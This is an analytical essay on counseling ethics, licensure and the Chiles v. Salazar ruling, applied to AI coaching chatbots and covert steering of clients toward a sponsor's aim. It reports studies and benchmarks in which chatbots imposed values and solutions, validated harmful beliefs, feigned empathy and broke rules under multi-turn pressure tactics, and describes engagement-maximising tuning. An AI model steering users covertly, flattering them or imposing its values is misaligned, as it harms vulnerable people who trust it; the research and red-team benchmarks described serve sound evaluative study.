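# Professional safeguards of counseling and their equivalents in AI coaching

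## Counseling, coaching and directive influence

Counseling, psychotherapy and coaching are all ways of helping a person change through conversation. Psychotherapists treat mental disorders and long-standing emotional trouble, such as depression or the after-effects of trauma. Counselors do much of the same work, and many licensed counselors in the United States call it therapy. They also help with narrower problems, such as grief or a career decision. Coaches work with clients on goals such as a promotion, weight loss or better sleep. All three kinds of practitioner may try to change what a client wants, believes or does. US states license therapists and counselors but not coaches.

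### The human coaching market

The International Coaching Federation (ICF), the largest association of coaches, says that therapy deals with pain, dysfunction and conflict, often with roots in the past, while coaching focuses on the future and on plans the client can act on. OLLI at UNT's *Definition of Coaching*, a handout from a lifelong-learning program in Texas, reproduces this distinction. In WBHM's *Life coach or therapist?*, a practicing therapist objects that therapists also work on the present and on future goals, and cites an academic estimate that 25% to 50% of people who see a life coach have a mental health condition. Even the low end of that range would mean that many coaching clients have conditions that therapists treat.

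Other sources also find that coaching overlaps with counseling. *Where Life Coaching Ends and Therapy Begins*, an article in a psychology journal, calls the distinctions "increasingly blurry" and notes that coaches face no requirements for education, training, licensing or supervision. *When is a life coach a counselor?*, from ASWB, the association of social work licensing boards, discusses a court case in which the judges recognized a significant overlap between counseling and life coaching. The association was unhappy with this because it gives people who want to abolish licenses an argument for doing so.

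After a state senator proposed a mandatory register of life coaches, Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR) reviewed whether the state should create one. OPLR's *Sunrise Review Life Coaching* (2024) reports that no US state requires a license for life coaching. Staff searched online and found about 220 people advertising as coaches in Utah, under more than 100 different titles, including a horse coach, a "boy mom" coach and an Andean shaman. Around 40% of the sample made claims that may fall within the regulated practice of mental health therapy. Only about one in ten of the coaches who claimed to address mental health conditions held a therapist's license.

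OPLR also surveyed every licensed therapist in the state. About a third of those who replied had seen at least one client who reported harm from a life coach or similar practitioner. The harms included sexual relationships, mistaken diagnoses and mishandling of suicidal clients. Only 23% of the therapists replied, and those most annoyed about coaches had the most reason to reply, so OPLR treats the one-third figure as an upper limit. The figure is a share of therapists, so it doesn't show what share of coaching clients are harmed.

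OPLR advised against both a license and a voluntary register for coaches. It could not clearly define the job, because on its reading anyone who gives advice for money could count as a coach. It also worried that the worst coaches would use the label "state-registered" to attract clients. It preferred to tighten the law on who may treat mental health conditions and to fund investigators to search for offenders.

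The remaining safeguard is voluntary credentials. The International Coaching Federation (ICF) offers three, which require between 60 and 200 hours of coaching education, according to OPLR. Under *Expectations of ICF Coaches*, members and credential-holders pledge to follow a code of ethics, and a coach who breaks it may have to take further training or may lose the credential. Health and wellness coaches have a similar body with a similar code. But coaches can work without an ICF credential, even after losing one. So it is often fairer to compare an AI coach with human coaches than with supervised clinicians who could lose their licenses.

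### AI coaches in 2026

An AI coach is any automated conversational system that people use to change their habits, feelings or decisions. The definition includes products that are not sold as coaching, because most of this use seems to happen on them.

Some companies and universities build chatbots for therapy. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, names Wysa, the now defunct Woebot, and Therabot, which was developed by researchers at Dartmouth. Clinicians help design products like Wysa, which often run on prewritten scripts, direct users in crisis to emergency help, and are labeled as an addition to professional care. The evidence for such products is mixed. In a 2025 randomized trial, Therabot reduced depressive symptoms more than a waiting list did, which is encouraging, but a waiting list is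 a weak comparison. Wysa did not outperform a waiting list in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, a London trial with patients waiting for therapy on the National Health Service. Depression scores changed by about 2.6 points on average both with and without the app. The trial is weak evidence either way because it randomized only 76 people and lost 30 of them.

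Other AI coaches are part of human services. Talkspace, an online therapy company with 6,000 licensed professionals, has an AI agent named Tee. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the company uses AI to provide everyday support between sessions and to pass on signs of risk. People also turn to wellness apps, digital companions and, above all, general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for help with anything from a diet plan to a failing marriage. According to the psychiatry editorial, general chatbots are far more popular than purpose-built products, and survey data suggest that more Americans may get mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other single provider. The editorial also notes that a company can escape the rules on therapy by presenting its product as coaching, life advice or support.

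The best single figure for how many people use AI this way comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In this Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026, 10% said that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. In the same survey, 4% used chatbots for companionship and 20% for diet and fitness information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Some of the diet and fitness use is coaching, and some is closer to looking up calorie counts.

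The figure depends on how the question is worded. KFF (2026), a health research organization, ran a poll a week later and found that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about mental health, including people who only looked up symptoms. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns, as one might with a companion, 9% said they had done so, close to Pew's figure. This use is much more common among young people. The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and most of those who had sought help this way had told nobody.

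### Aim and manner

Directive influence, or steering, is a helper's deliberate effort to move a client toward a particular choice, belief or desire. Coaches disagree about how much steering is appropriate. Some practice what the Institute of Coaching's *Introduction to the Coaching Profession* calls "pure" non-directive coaching, while others also give advice.

Steering has an aim, which is the outcome the helper works toward, and a manner, which is how the helper presses for it. Either can easily be directive without the other. A running coach who shouts at a client to finish the last mile has a rough manner, but the client chose the aim and is paying the coach to push that hard.

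The opposite combination is harder to spot. In a hypothetical case, a client has come back from sick leave to a thirty-hour week and sleeps badly. Her employer offers her free coaching, from either a person or a program, and she asks the coach only for help with sleep. The employer is paying because it wants her back at full-time hours, and the coach works toward that without telling her.

The coach never argues with her. In the second week she mentions that she feels calmer on her short days, and a minute later that she misses her old team. The coach asks about the team. When she worries about money, the coach asks what a full paycheck would change. When she says a free afternoon has done her good, the coach changes the subject. The coach also gives her sensible advice about sleep, such as getting up at the same time every day. After two months she says she would like to try full-time hours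 again, and she believes the idea was her own.

The employer set the aim of those sessions, and the coach conveyed it by choosing which of her remarks to follow up. A listener who scored the sessions for warmth and respect would still find little to criticize. Choosing remarks this way is a respectable technique, and motivational interviewing (MI), a counseling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change without arguing for them, depends on the same kind of choice.

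The pressure was wrong even if full-time work turns out to suit her and a regular week helps her sleep. She had asked for help with something else, the pressure served somebody with a financial interest in her answer, and she could not refuse it because she didn't know it was there.

Real products come fairly close to this. Travelers, the largest workers' compensation insurer in the United States, offers injured employees an app named Wysa for Return to Work. According to Wysa (2024), the app originated in Travelers' search for ways to cut the cost of claims. *Evaluating a Digital Mental Health Intervention (Wysa) for Workers' Compensation Claimants*, by Iglesias, Sinha and colleagues, describes a 12-week program in which a chatbot delivers cognitive behavioral therapy, motivational interviewing and sleep meditations, among other things. One stated goal is to get people back to work sooner.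 Iglesias, Sinha and their colleagues all worked for either Travelers or Wysa.

Travelers announced in 2022 that users of the app missed about a third fewer workdays than non-users in early pilot results, and Wysa puts the savings at $21 million. Those numbers deserve some caution because the announcement compares users with non-users, and the more motivated workers may have returned to work sooner anyway. Iglesias and colleagues set out to measure whether injured workers would take up the app and keep using it, not whether it gets them back to work sooner. Of the 5,150 claimants who qualified for the study, some of whom went into a control group, 190 finished setting up the app.

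The main difference from the sleep client's case is that the Travelers app states its aim in its name, "Return to Work." Injured workers who open it have at least had notice, and most people evidently felt free to ignore it. The aim is not wrong in itself, since many people on sick leave want to go back. *Pilot Trial of Workable* describes a web program, supported by a therapist, that teaches people on sick leave to question their stressful thoughts about returning to work. The problem in the sleep client's case is that nobody asked her whether she wanted to go back.

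Under the ICF's code, the sponsor is whoever pays for, arranges or defines the coaching, and the coach must communicate with both client and sponsor before it begins. AI coaching also has sponsors, such as employers. Wysa tells employers that untreated depression and anxiety cost them $580 per employee a year in absence, lost productivity and turnover. L.E.K. Consulting's *When AI Enters the Therapy Room* (2026) observes that one person may get such support through an employer, an auto insurer and a life insurer at once, so that "the same underlying 'life' can be monetized multiple times". Each payer may want something slightly different from that person.

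With an AI coach, the deliberate part of steering comes from the provider, the company or institution that runs the coach and decides what to build it for. A provider can set an aim without writing it down. The psychiatry editorial argues that companies tune general chatbots to keep people talking, which, if true, is an aim that hardly any user asked for. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) argues that nobody is straightforwardly responsible for a chatbot's advice, because responsibility is spread across designers, service providers, regulators and users. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. In the sleep client's case, at least, an investigator could find both the employer that signed the contract and the provider that accepted it.

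### Four questions for every safeguard

Licenses, supervision, complaint procedures and the other safeguards are meant to protect clients. The answers to four questions determine whether any of them would have helped the sleep client.

1. What does the safeguard observe? Somebody who reads the transcripts of her sessions sees kind, open questions. Somebody who reads the employer's contract with the provider sees full-time hours. In the Travelers study neither the insurer nor the researchers could read the chats, which is good for the workers' privacy, but it also means that none of them could have noticed any steering.

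2. Who judges, and how independent are they of the helper? A provider that grades its own coach has a stake in the grade. So does an employer that is paying for a particular result.

3. Does the safeguard act before, during or after the influence? A check before the first session could keep the employer's aim out altogether. A complaint comes when she is already back at full time, and only if she has found out.

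4. What follows a breach? An ICF coach can lose a credential and a therapist can lose the right to practice. A provider might only have to reword its instructions to the chatbot.

An AI equivalent of a safeguard counts as workable if it answers each of these questions in a way that somebody could carry out. This is a fairly low bar, since a workable check can still look only at the coach's manner, but many proposals would fail it. For example, a promise that independent experts will monitor the coach for manipulation is not workable until somebody decides which records the experts read, who pays them, how soon they review the records, and what they can do to the provider if they find manipulation.

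## The rule against imposing values

Counselors' codes of ethics contain the safeguard that deals most directly with steering clients. Section A.4.b of the American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* requires counselors to be aware of "their own values, attitudes, beliefs, and behaviors" and to avoid imposing them on clients. Counselors must also seek training in areas where they risk doing so, especially if their values conflict with the client's goals or are discriminatory. For example, a counselor who disapproves of divorce may not steer an unhappy wife toward staying married.

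Psychologists have a looser version of this rule. One of the five general principles in the American Psychological Association (APA) code is respect for people's rights and dignity, including their right to self-determination. But the principles are ideals, and according to the APA, "only the Standards provide a basis for enforcement", meaning the specific rules that follow the principles. A psychologist who pushes a client toward a decision can therefore be disciplined under the code only if doing so breaks one of those standards, most likely one against harming or exploiting clients.

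Both associations are rewriting their codes. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), an article from the national board that certifies counselors, describes a plan for a shorter American Counseling Association (ACA) code, with separate guidelines on fast-changing subjects such as AI. On its *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) web page, the ACA promised the final text for fall 2026, but by late November it had not announced a new code on its news page, so the 2014 edition still seems to be in force. The draft preamble keeps respect for autonomy as a principle and adds self-awareness about one's own biases as a virtue. The APA is further behind. The program for its *Ethics Committee Presents*, a set of convention sessions in August 2026, still lists a discussion of the current draft, so the 2017 edition presumably applies.

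### What a counselor may still do

The rule restricts the goals a counselor may steer a client toward much more than how she steers him, so she doesn't have to be neutral. Under section A.1.c, counselor and client draw up a plan together and keep revising it, and the counselor can push quite hard toward a goal they have agreed on. If a client wants to stop drinking, his counselor may tell him that it's a bad idea to keep meeting his friends at the same bar. She may also challenge his beliefs. If he is convinced that everybody hates him, she should question that, because agreeing with him would be poor treatment. But she may not decide for him that he ought to stop drinking.

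The rule therefore suits the case of the sleep client, whose employer secretly wanted her back at full-time hours, better than a check on whether the coach was warm and polite. Read literally, however, it covers only the counselor's own values. The coach in that case may have no opinion about thirty-hour weeks, and the aim came from the employer.

Nearby sections of the code cover most of what this rule leaves out. Counselors must explain the purposes, goals and techniques of their services, and clients may refuse any service (A.2.b). A counselor who hid the employer's aim would break the duties to explain her services and to plan jointly with the client, regardless of her own views about work.

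The rule is hard to enforce because somebody has to notice the breach. The sleep client didn't, and the counselor may not either. If she thinks work is good for people, she will probably find a remark about the old team more interesting than one about a free afternoon, and she won't feel that she is imposing anything.

A transcript helps only if an investigator reads many sessions and compares the remarks the counselor followed up on with the ones she dropped, and the investigator would need a reason to do that. Scoring recorded sessions, a separate safeguard, comes closer to catching this pattern.

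Values are also hard to separate from professional opinions. "You might feel better if you saw less of your mother" is a prediction about the client's mood, which a counselor is qualified to make, but it is also a view about how much grown children owe their parents.

### Whether therapists change their clients' values

Some older research suggests that clients drift toward their therapists' values. In *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), the psychologist David Rosenthal measured 12 patients' moral values on sex, aggression and authority before and after therapy, and compared them with their therapists' values. Patients who improved had moved toward their therapist's values, while those who did not improve tended to move away. Later researchers called this value convergence, although Alan Tjeltveit argued in 1986 that "conversion" was a better word because the client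 is the one who moves.

Rosenthal's sample of twelve patients was very small, and recovery alone could also explain the result. A person who recovers from depression may become less harsh and more relaxed about authority or sex without anyone's influence, and may end up closer to the values of a therapist who wasn't depressed to begin with. Comparing improved and unimproved patients doesn't separate this effect from the therapist's influence.

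Timothy Kelly and Hans Strupp studied 36 pairs of patients and therapists in 1992, using a survey in which people rank values by importance. Patients who took on their therapist's values had improved more, but mainly according to the therapists' own ratings. This weakens the idea that adopting the therapist's values is part of getting better, because a therapist may think a patient is doing well when he has come to share her values.

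These studies are too small and too indirect to show how much therapists influence their clients, and they were not designed to separate deliberate steering from ordinary influence. They do give a good reason not to rely on a therapist's own judgment of whether she has imposed her values. They also raise the concern that a chatbot with one set of leanings could influence millions of people in the same direction. Human therapists probably influence clients in various directions, because they disagree about religion, family and work.

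### Chatbots that lecture

Researchers have begun to test AI against the professional codes. In the most detailed attempt, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues at Brown University examined 137 counseling sessions with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind modern chatbots.

In 110 of the sessions, seven trained peer counselors from an online support platform played the client. They wrote instructions telling the models to practice cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, and revised them as problems came up. The models included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The work lasted 18 months, until October 2024, and a researcher sat in on 60 group discussions of what the counselors had seen. The study analyzes those discussions, not the sessions, which remain private.

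The other 27 sessions were simulations. The researchers took published conversations between clients and human peer counselors, fed the client's side to a model, and had it write the counselor's replies. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed the results independently. The researchers identified 15 risks from all these comments and matched them to professional codes, mainly the APA's.

| Theme | Risks |
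|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; "gaslighting" |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand or feel; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot errors; mishandling crises; working beyond its competence; abandoning the client |

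The risks grouped under poor collaboration are the most relevant to steering clients. The chatbots wrote long replies that left clients little room to respond, and one psychologist described a session as "more like a lecture than a therapy session". They also told clients what was wrong and how to fix it before learning much about the situation. Another psychologist complained that the chatbot would "lecture the client into change", and a peer counselor noticed that it kept offering unneeded advice.

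The psychologists thought it was worse for the chatbot to hand clients solutions than to talk too much. In this kind of therapy, clients are supposed to examine their own thoughts and come up with their own solutions. If the chatbot supplies one in its second message, the client can only accept it or argue with it.

The same chatbots could also be far too agreeable. One client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot treated this as a painful fact and sympathized with her for being a burden, where a therapist would have asked how she knew. The chatbots pressed their advice on people but did not question the beliefs behind the problem. A provider that trains its model to stop lecturing may well make it even more agreeable.

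The behavior the study calls gaslighting is harder to judge. A peer counselor reported that a chatbot had blamed the counselor's own actions for contributing to their mental health problems. Telling someone this without grounds is unkind, but people's habits often do prolong their troubles, and a therapist sometimes has good reason to point that out. The study's label is therefore fair only if the chatbot was guessing.

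The clearest breach of the rule on values appears in the table as cultural bias. A user from the Global South was upset because looking after themselves had put them in conflict with their family's values. The chatbot talked about independence and personal boundaries, although the user was clearly worried about their role in the family, according to the peer counselor who described the case. The chatbot introduced an aim of its own, probably absorbed from its training text, and kindly worked toward it.

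Iftikhar and colleagues show that these failures happen, but they don't count how many sessions contained each one, and they didn't put human counselors through the same review. In the simulated sessions, the client's lines came from a conversation with somebody else, so the client couldn't object to a lecture or steer the chatbot away from it. Some of the standards are also very strict. The psychologists counted any claim by a chatbot to understand or relate to the client as deceptive, a standard hardly any conversational system could meet. The models are also several generations old.

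The bigger limitation for steering is that most of the collaboration risks concern the coach's manner, and the sleep client's coach would have done rather well at avoiding them.

### Benchmarks in Australia and China

*PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare many models quickly. It is based on 392 principles from Australian codes and policies for psychologists and psychiatrists. Its 1,377 multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows the rules, and its 2,612 open questions test how it behaves. Other AI models wrote most of the questions, using instructions that a clinical psychologist and a psychiatrist helped refine.

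An AI judge first checks whether an answer to an open question is of acceptable quality, then looks for eight kinds of violation, such as a breach of confidentiality, a false claim to be a psychologist or a conflict of interest. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as unethical. Shen and colleagues tested 14 fairly small models of up to 14 billion parameters. The best on the open questions, a general model called Qwen2.5-14B, gave ethical answers 85% of the time. The worst, SQPsychLLM-8B, did so 10% of the time, partly because more than half of its answers failed the quality check.

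SQPsychLLM-8B is one of five specialist mental health models in the test, four of which scored lower on the open questions than the general models they were built from. Training on therapy conversations apparently made them sound like therapists, and SQPsychLLM-8B often passed itself off as one. Refusing to answer did not reliably indicate good conduct. The medical model Med42 refused about a third of the questions, one of the highest rates in the test, but gave ethical answers only 37% of the time.

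But this benchmark provides little information about steering. It groups manipulation and coercion under a general heading of misconduct and has no separate category for imposing values. Each test is also a single question and answer, while the sleep client's coach took two months to steer the client.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, test longer conversations. Their benchmark, MindEth-Bench, was published in October 2026 and has 1,058 scenarios in Chinese, based on 106 principles from Chinese law and professional codes. An AI model plays the client and tries to talk the counselor into breaking a particular rule. It can use ten kinds of pressure, such as inventing a deadline, pleading helplessness, or starting with a small request and building up to larger ones.

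Before each message, the program tries up to 20 possible continuations on the model under test and looks for one that leads to a breach. It favors tactics that have worked, but gives some extra weight to those it has rarely tried. The conversation ends at the first breach or after 15 replies.

| Model | Breach in first reply | Breach by the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13% | 52% |
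| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 72% |
| SoulChat | 28% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 81% |
| ChatCounselor | 67% | 94% |

Judging models by their first reply evidently makes them look much better than they are. GPT-5.5 later failed about a quarter of the scenarios it had handled correctly at first. SoulChat and ChatCounselor, the two models made for mental health support, also did badly here. The scenarios closest to the rule on values were those about fairness, respect, autonomy and well-being. On these, the seven open-weight models (those anyone can download) committed a breach in 26% of first replies and in 70% of conversations overall.

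These figures come from a stress test and shouldn't be taken as the failure rate in ordinary use. Qwen3-32B committed a breach in 31% of the scenarios when the simulated client picked its tactics at random, compared with 56% with the search. No human counselors took the test, so nobody knows how many of them would avoid a breach through 15 rounds with a client who can rehearse every line. Qwen3-32B also played the client and judged the replies, including its own. Two experts checked a sample of 100 conversations and disagreed with roughly one in ten of the breaches it had flagged there.

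A more basic limitation of MindEth-Bench as a test of steering is that the pressure comes from the client. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks whether to end a relationship. The model first helps the user think it over, then recommends leaving after repeated pressure. That may be bad counseling, but it is strange to call it imposing values when the user pressed for an opinion. The sleep client, by contrast, never asked her coach whether she should work full time. A model could resist all ten tactics and still follow its provider's instructions to persuade her.

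### One chatbot under many national codes

National codes agree on the broad principles, such as avoiding harm and staying within one's competence. They differ more in the details, so a chatbot that answers people everywhere can't easily follow all of them. The Chinese benchmark, for example, counts it as a breach for a chatbot acting as a counselor to tell a user that their symptoms match a psychological disorder, because counselors in China, unlike many in the US, may not diagnose. The rules on treating people against their will also differ. Shen and colleagues point out that many US jurisdictions decide mainly on whether a person is an imminent danger to themselves or others, while Australia also considers whether the person needs treatment and can make the decision.

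Chatbots seem to default to American rules. PsychEthicsBench instructed models to answer its open questions in the context of Australia, but nearly all of them still mentioned American institutions or services. Some gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is of little use to someone in Australia.

A provider can fix most of this by asking where the user is and changing the hotline number, the advice on diagnosis and the emergency procedure to match. Values shouldn't be set by country, because the rule protects the individual client rather than her country's customs. A chatbot imposes values if it tells every user to set boundaries with their mother, or if it learns that a woman is from the Global South and assumes she wants to obey her family. She may have opened the app because she doesn't want to. The better approach, found in the American counseling code, is to ask the client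 what she wants and plan from there. This requires no country-specific setting, although a chatbot can still ignore her answer.

### What a failed test leads to

A counselor who breaks the code may have to answer to an ethics committee or a licensing board, but nothing comparable happens when a model fails one of these tests. The researchers publish the score, and the provider can fix the problem, dispute the method or do nothing. The people who received bad counseling from the model don't hear about it.

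The tests have some advantages over the way professions enforce their codes. They don't depend on a client noticing a breach and complaining, they can take place before anyone uses the product, and the researchers don't work for the provider. But the researchers test a model under their own instructions, while clients use it under the provider's instructions, which would contain any hidden aim of an employer.

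A better test for steering would use the finished product. A tester could run the same simulated client, with the same mixed feelings about work, through the coach as a private customer and as an employee of a company that wants people back full time. If the coach follows up on different remarks in the two versions, someone should ask why. The test would take many runs, since chatbots vary from one conversation to the next, but no new technology. The provider would have to let outsiders test the version that employers buy, and someone would need the power to stop the sale if the answers differed.

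## Licensure

A state that licenses counselors forbids unlicensed people to do certain work or use certain titles. A licensing board, the public body that grants the licenses, can fine licensees who break its rules, or suspend or revoke their licenses. Licensure is harder to escape than a professional association's code of ethics, because an association can discipline only its members, and a counselor who dislikes the code can resign.

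### How a counselor gets and keeps a license

Requirements vary between US states, but getting and keeping a counseling license usually involves four steps. A candidate first earns a master's degree in counseling, which takes two or three years and includes several hundred hours of practice with real clients. She then works under a more senior clinician, typically for 2,000 to 4,000 hours, before she may practice alone. She also has to pass an exam, for which most states use one of two national tests, one on general counseling knowledge and the other on what a counselor should do in specific cases. Once licensed, she renews the license every few years by paying a fee and taking continuing education, which usually includes some hours on ethics.

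The supervised hours required for a license are the only long period in which someone regularly reviews how a counselor treats clients. The examination tests what she knows on one day. Renewal mostly requires proof that she attended some courses, so a counselor who has picked up bad habits over ten years can keep her license without anyone having watched her work in that time. The board usually hears about her sessions only if a client complains.

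### Protected titles and protected work

Some licensing laws restrict who may use a title, while others restrict who may do the work. Nevada has both kinds. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits people without a government credential from calling themselves therapists, psychotherapists or counselors, and older Nevada laws already forbid unlicensed people to practice these professions. Vermont allows psychotherapists to practice without a license once they are on a state roster, and the Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026), an act on AI in mental health care, counts "a nonlicensed or noncertified psychotherapist" as a mental health professional.

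A law that protects a title leaves clients free to hire anyone, provided the helper is honest about having no license. It is also easy to enforce, because an investigator only has to read the advertisement. But it is just as easy to get around, because an unlicensed helper who may not use the word "therapist" can call herself a coach and hold the same conversations.

A law that allows only license holders to do certain work must define that work. Surgery is fairly easy to define. Counseling is much harder, because priests, friends and personal trainers also talk with people about their problems. A definition broad enough to cover all coaching could make many of these ordinary conversations illegal, but coaches could easily avoid a narrow one. Utah's licensing reviewers faced this problem when they tried to define life coaching, and they gave up.

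### Whether licensed therapists get better results

Researchers have rarely compared licensed and unlicensed therapists directly, partly because practicing without a license is illegal in many places. They have more often compared professionals with paraprofessionals, who have some training but no professional degree. Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 such studies in *Comparative Effectiveness of Paraprofessional and Professional Helpers* (1979). In nearly all of them, the paraprofessionals did as well as the professionals or better.

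Critics objected that many of those studies were badly designed and that some of the "professionals" had little training. In *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?* (1985), Jeffrey Berman and Nicholas Norton excluded the weaker studies and still found no overall difference in the remaining 32.

In the best-known experiment, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley sent troubled male college students either to experienced therapists or to professors whom students found easy to talk to (*Specific vs Nonspecific Factors in Psychotherapy*, 1979). On average, the professors' clients improved as much as the therapists' did. The groups had only about 15 students each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

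Some later research is more favorable to training. *Graduate Training in Psychotherapy* (David Stein and Michael Lambert, 1995) found modest advantages for therapists with more training, including fewer clients who dropped out. Experience doesn't seem to help much. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Simon Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients and found that the average therapist's results got very slightly worse over the years.

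Licenses may still be useful despite these results. The paraprofessionals in these studies often worked under professional supervision, with clients whose problems were fairly mild. Those conditions are very different from a stranger offering counseling online without supervision. Average outcomes are also a poor measure of rare disasters. Even if the typical licensed therapist is no better than a kind professor, a license might be worthwhile if it keeps out a few people who would sleep with their clients or miss a suicide risk.

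The research weakens one common argument against AI coaches, that they must be worse because they have no degree. Testing a coach on clients, as in the Therabot trial, is a better way to find out how well it works. This is easier for software than for a profession, because every client uses the same product.

### What a license requires of a counselor who steers

None of the four steps involves asking what a counselor wants her clients to choose. The sleep client's employer secretly wanted the client back at full-time hours, and it could have hired a counselor with a perfect record and given her the same instructions.

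A license comes with rules of conduct, some of which apply to steering clients. Colorado requires licensed therapists to follow the generally recognized standards of their professional associations, which presumably include the rule against imposing values. It also forbids them to exercise "undue influence" on a client. A counselor who worked toward the employer's goal without her client's knowledge would probably break both rules, but the board could act only if it found out.

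Rules like these restrict how a counselor influences a client or bar her from hiding what she is doing. A state could go further and use the license to forbid particular aims of counseling. Colorado tried this, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026.

### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy with her clients, some of whom are minors. According to her complaint, she starts with no goals of her own and asks clients about theirs, much as the counselors' code requires. Some are content with their sexual orientation and gender identity and want help with something else, such as family relationships. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions or feel at ease with their bodies.

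In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors. The law defines this as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including attempts to change behavior or reduce same-sex attraction. It expressly allows counselors to offer acceptance and support to clients exploring their identity, and to assist clients undergoing gender transition.

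Chiles asked the courts to stop Colorado from applying the law to her conversations, but she did not object to its ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. A district court and an appeals court both refused her request. They reasoned that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so Colorado needed only a rational basis for it.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this by 8 votes to 1, in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch. American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means that the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They are even more suspicious of viewpoint discrimination, where a law allows one opinion on a subject and forbids the opposite one. The majority held that Colorado had done this, because Chiles could help a gay teenager accept his orientation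 but had to refuse if he asked for help in changing it. It also held that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct, since all she did was speak.

The decision is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because it leaves the ban on physical methods in place and sends the case back to the lower courts to apply a tougher test. But the Court made clear that laws of this kind almost never pass that test.

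Colorado argued that states have always been free to forbid substandard care, even when the care consists of words. The majority rejected all three comparisons Colorado offered.

The majority rejected the comparison with licensing laws partly because the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates from 1976, which is too recent to show a long tradition. The majority also said that licensing laws "have traditionally addressed what qualifications an individual must possess" before practicing. A state's interest in qualifications doesn't automatically give it the right to dictate a professional's point of view.

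Informed-consent laws, which require a doctor to explain an operation and its risks, did not support Colorado's case either. They regulate speech that accompanies a physical act that would be an assault without the patient's consent, and they usually require the doctor to disclose only uncontroversial facts. Chiles performed no physical act, and the state wanted to silence an opinion.

Finally, Colorado compared its law to malpractice law, which lets clients sue professionals who injure them by falling below the standard of care. A plaintiff must prove the injury and its cause, which leaves professionals some room to speak. Under Colorado's law, the state could punish Chiles for expressing a view even if nobody was hurt. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients consent to unorthodox treatment, which Colorado's law did not allow.

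The majority's most persuasive point concerns who decides what counts as substandard. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's reasoning, a state could then have forbidden counselors to tell gay clients that nothing was wrong with them, and courts would probably have upheld the law.

At oral argument, Colorado conceded that life coaches and other people without licenses could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. The law therefore restricted the aims of only the people with the most training, and a parent who wanted to change a teenager's orientation could have hired a coach instead.

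### The concurrence and the dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that regulate what counselors talk about without favoring one side of a debate. Colorado's law had taken a side in a heated debate, and Kagan thought a mirror-image law banning affirming therapy would be just as unconstitutional. A neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question", and courts might well review it less strictly, because it carries little risk that the government is suppressing ideas it dislikes.

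Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone. She pointed out that licensing has always both determined who may practice and held those people to a standard of care. She argued that no such standard can be neutral. A state may forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, and nobody thinks it must also forbid telling her to eat more. Patients can't judge treatments for themselves, so they need competent advice more than a debate.

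Jackson also relied on the evidence about conversion therapy. The American Psychological Association had found no empirical evidence that any therapy in childhood alters adult same-sex orientation, and former patients reported depression, shame and suicidal thoughts. In Jackson's view, Chiles could still praise the therapy in speeches and papers, and even give patients her opinion of it, but she could not practice it on minors. Jackson answered the point about 1952 by saying that a legislature can change the law when medical opinion changes, though a later change would have done little for a gay client in 1955.

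Jackson is right that a licensing board can't enforce a standard of care without deciding that some advice is bad. She and Kagan disagreed over how much regulation the ruling endangers. Jackson listed state rules that might now be unenforceable against therapists who only talk, such as bans on cruel treatment and duties to act in the client's best interests. Kagan answered in a footnote that quite a few of those rules were viewpoint-neutral. Jackson replied that a board can't decide what served a client's interests without taking a view of what the therapist should have said.

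Of the rules on Jackson's list, Colorado's rule against undue influence matters most for steering. It looks fairly safe because it applies equally to a counselor who pressures a client into full-time work and to one who pressures her into quitting, so the board doesn't have to prefer either outcome. The majority also accepted that states may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information when they sell their services. A law requiring a coach to disclose who is paying and what the payer wants would probably qualify, but a law forbidding coaches to encourage full-time work would probably be struck down.

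After *Chiles*, a state will find it hard to use licensing to prohibit aims it disapproves of. Rules against pressure and concealment have a much better chance of surviving a legal challenge, and they would also have helped the sleep client more.

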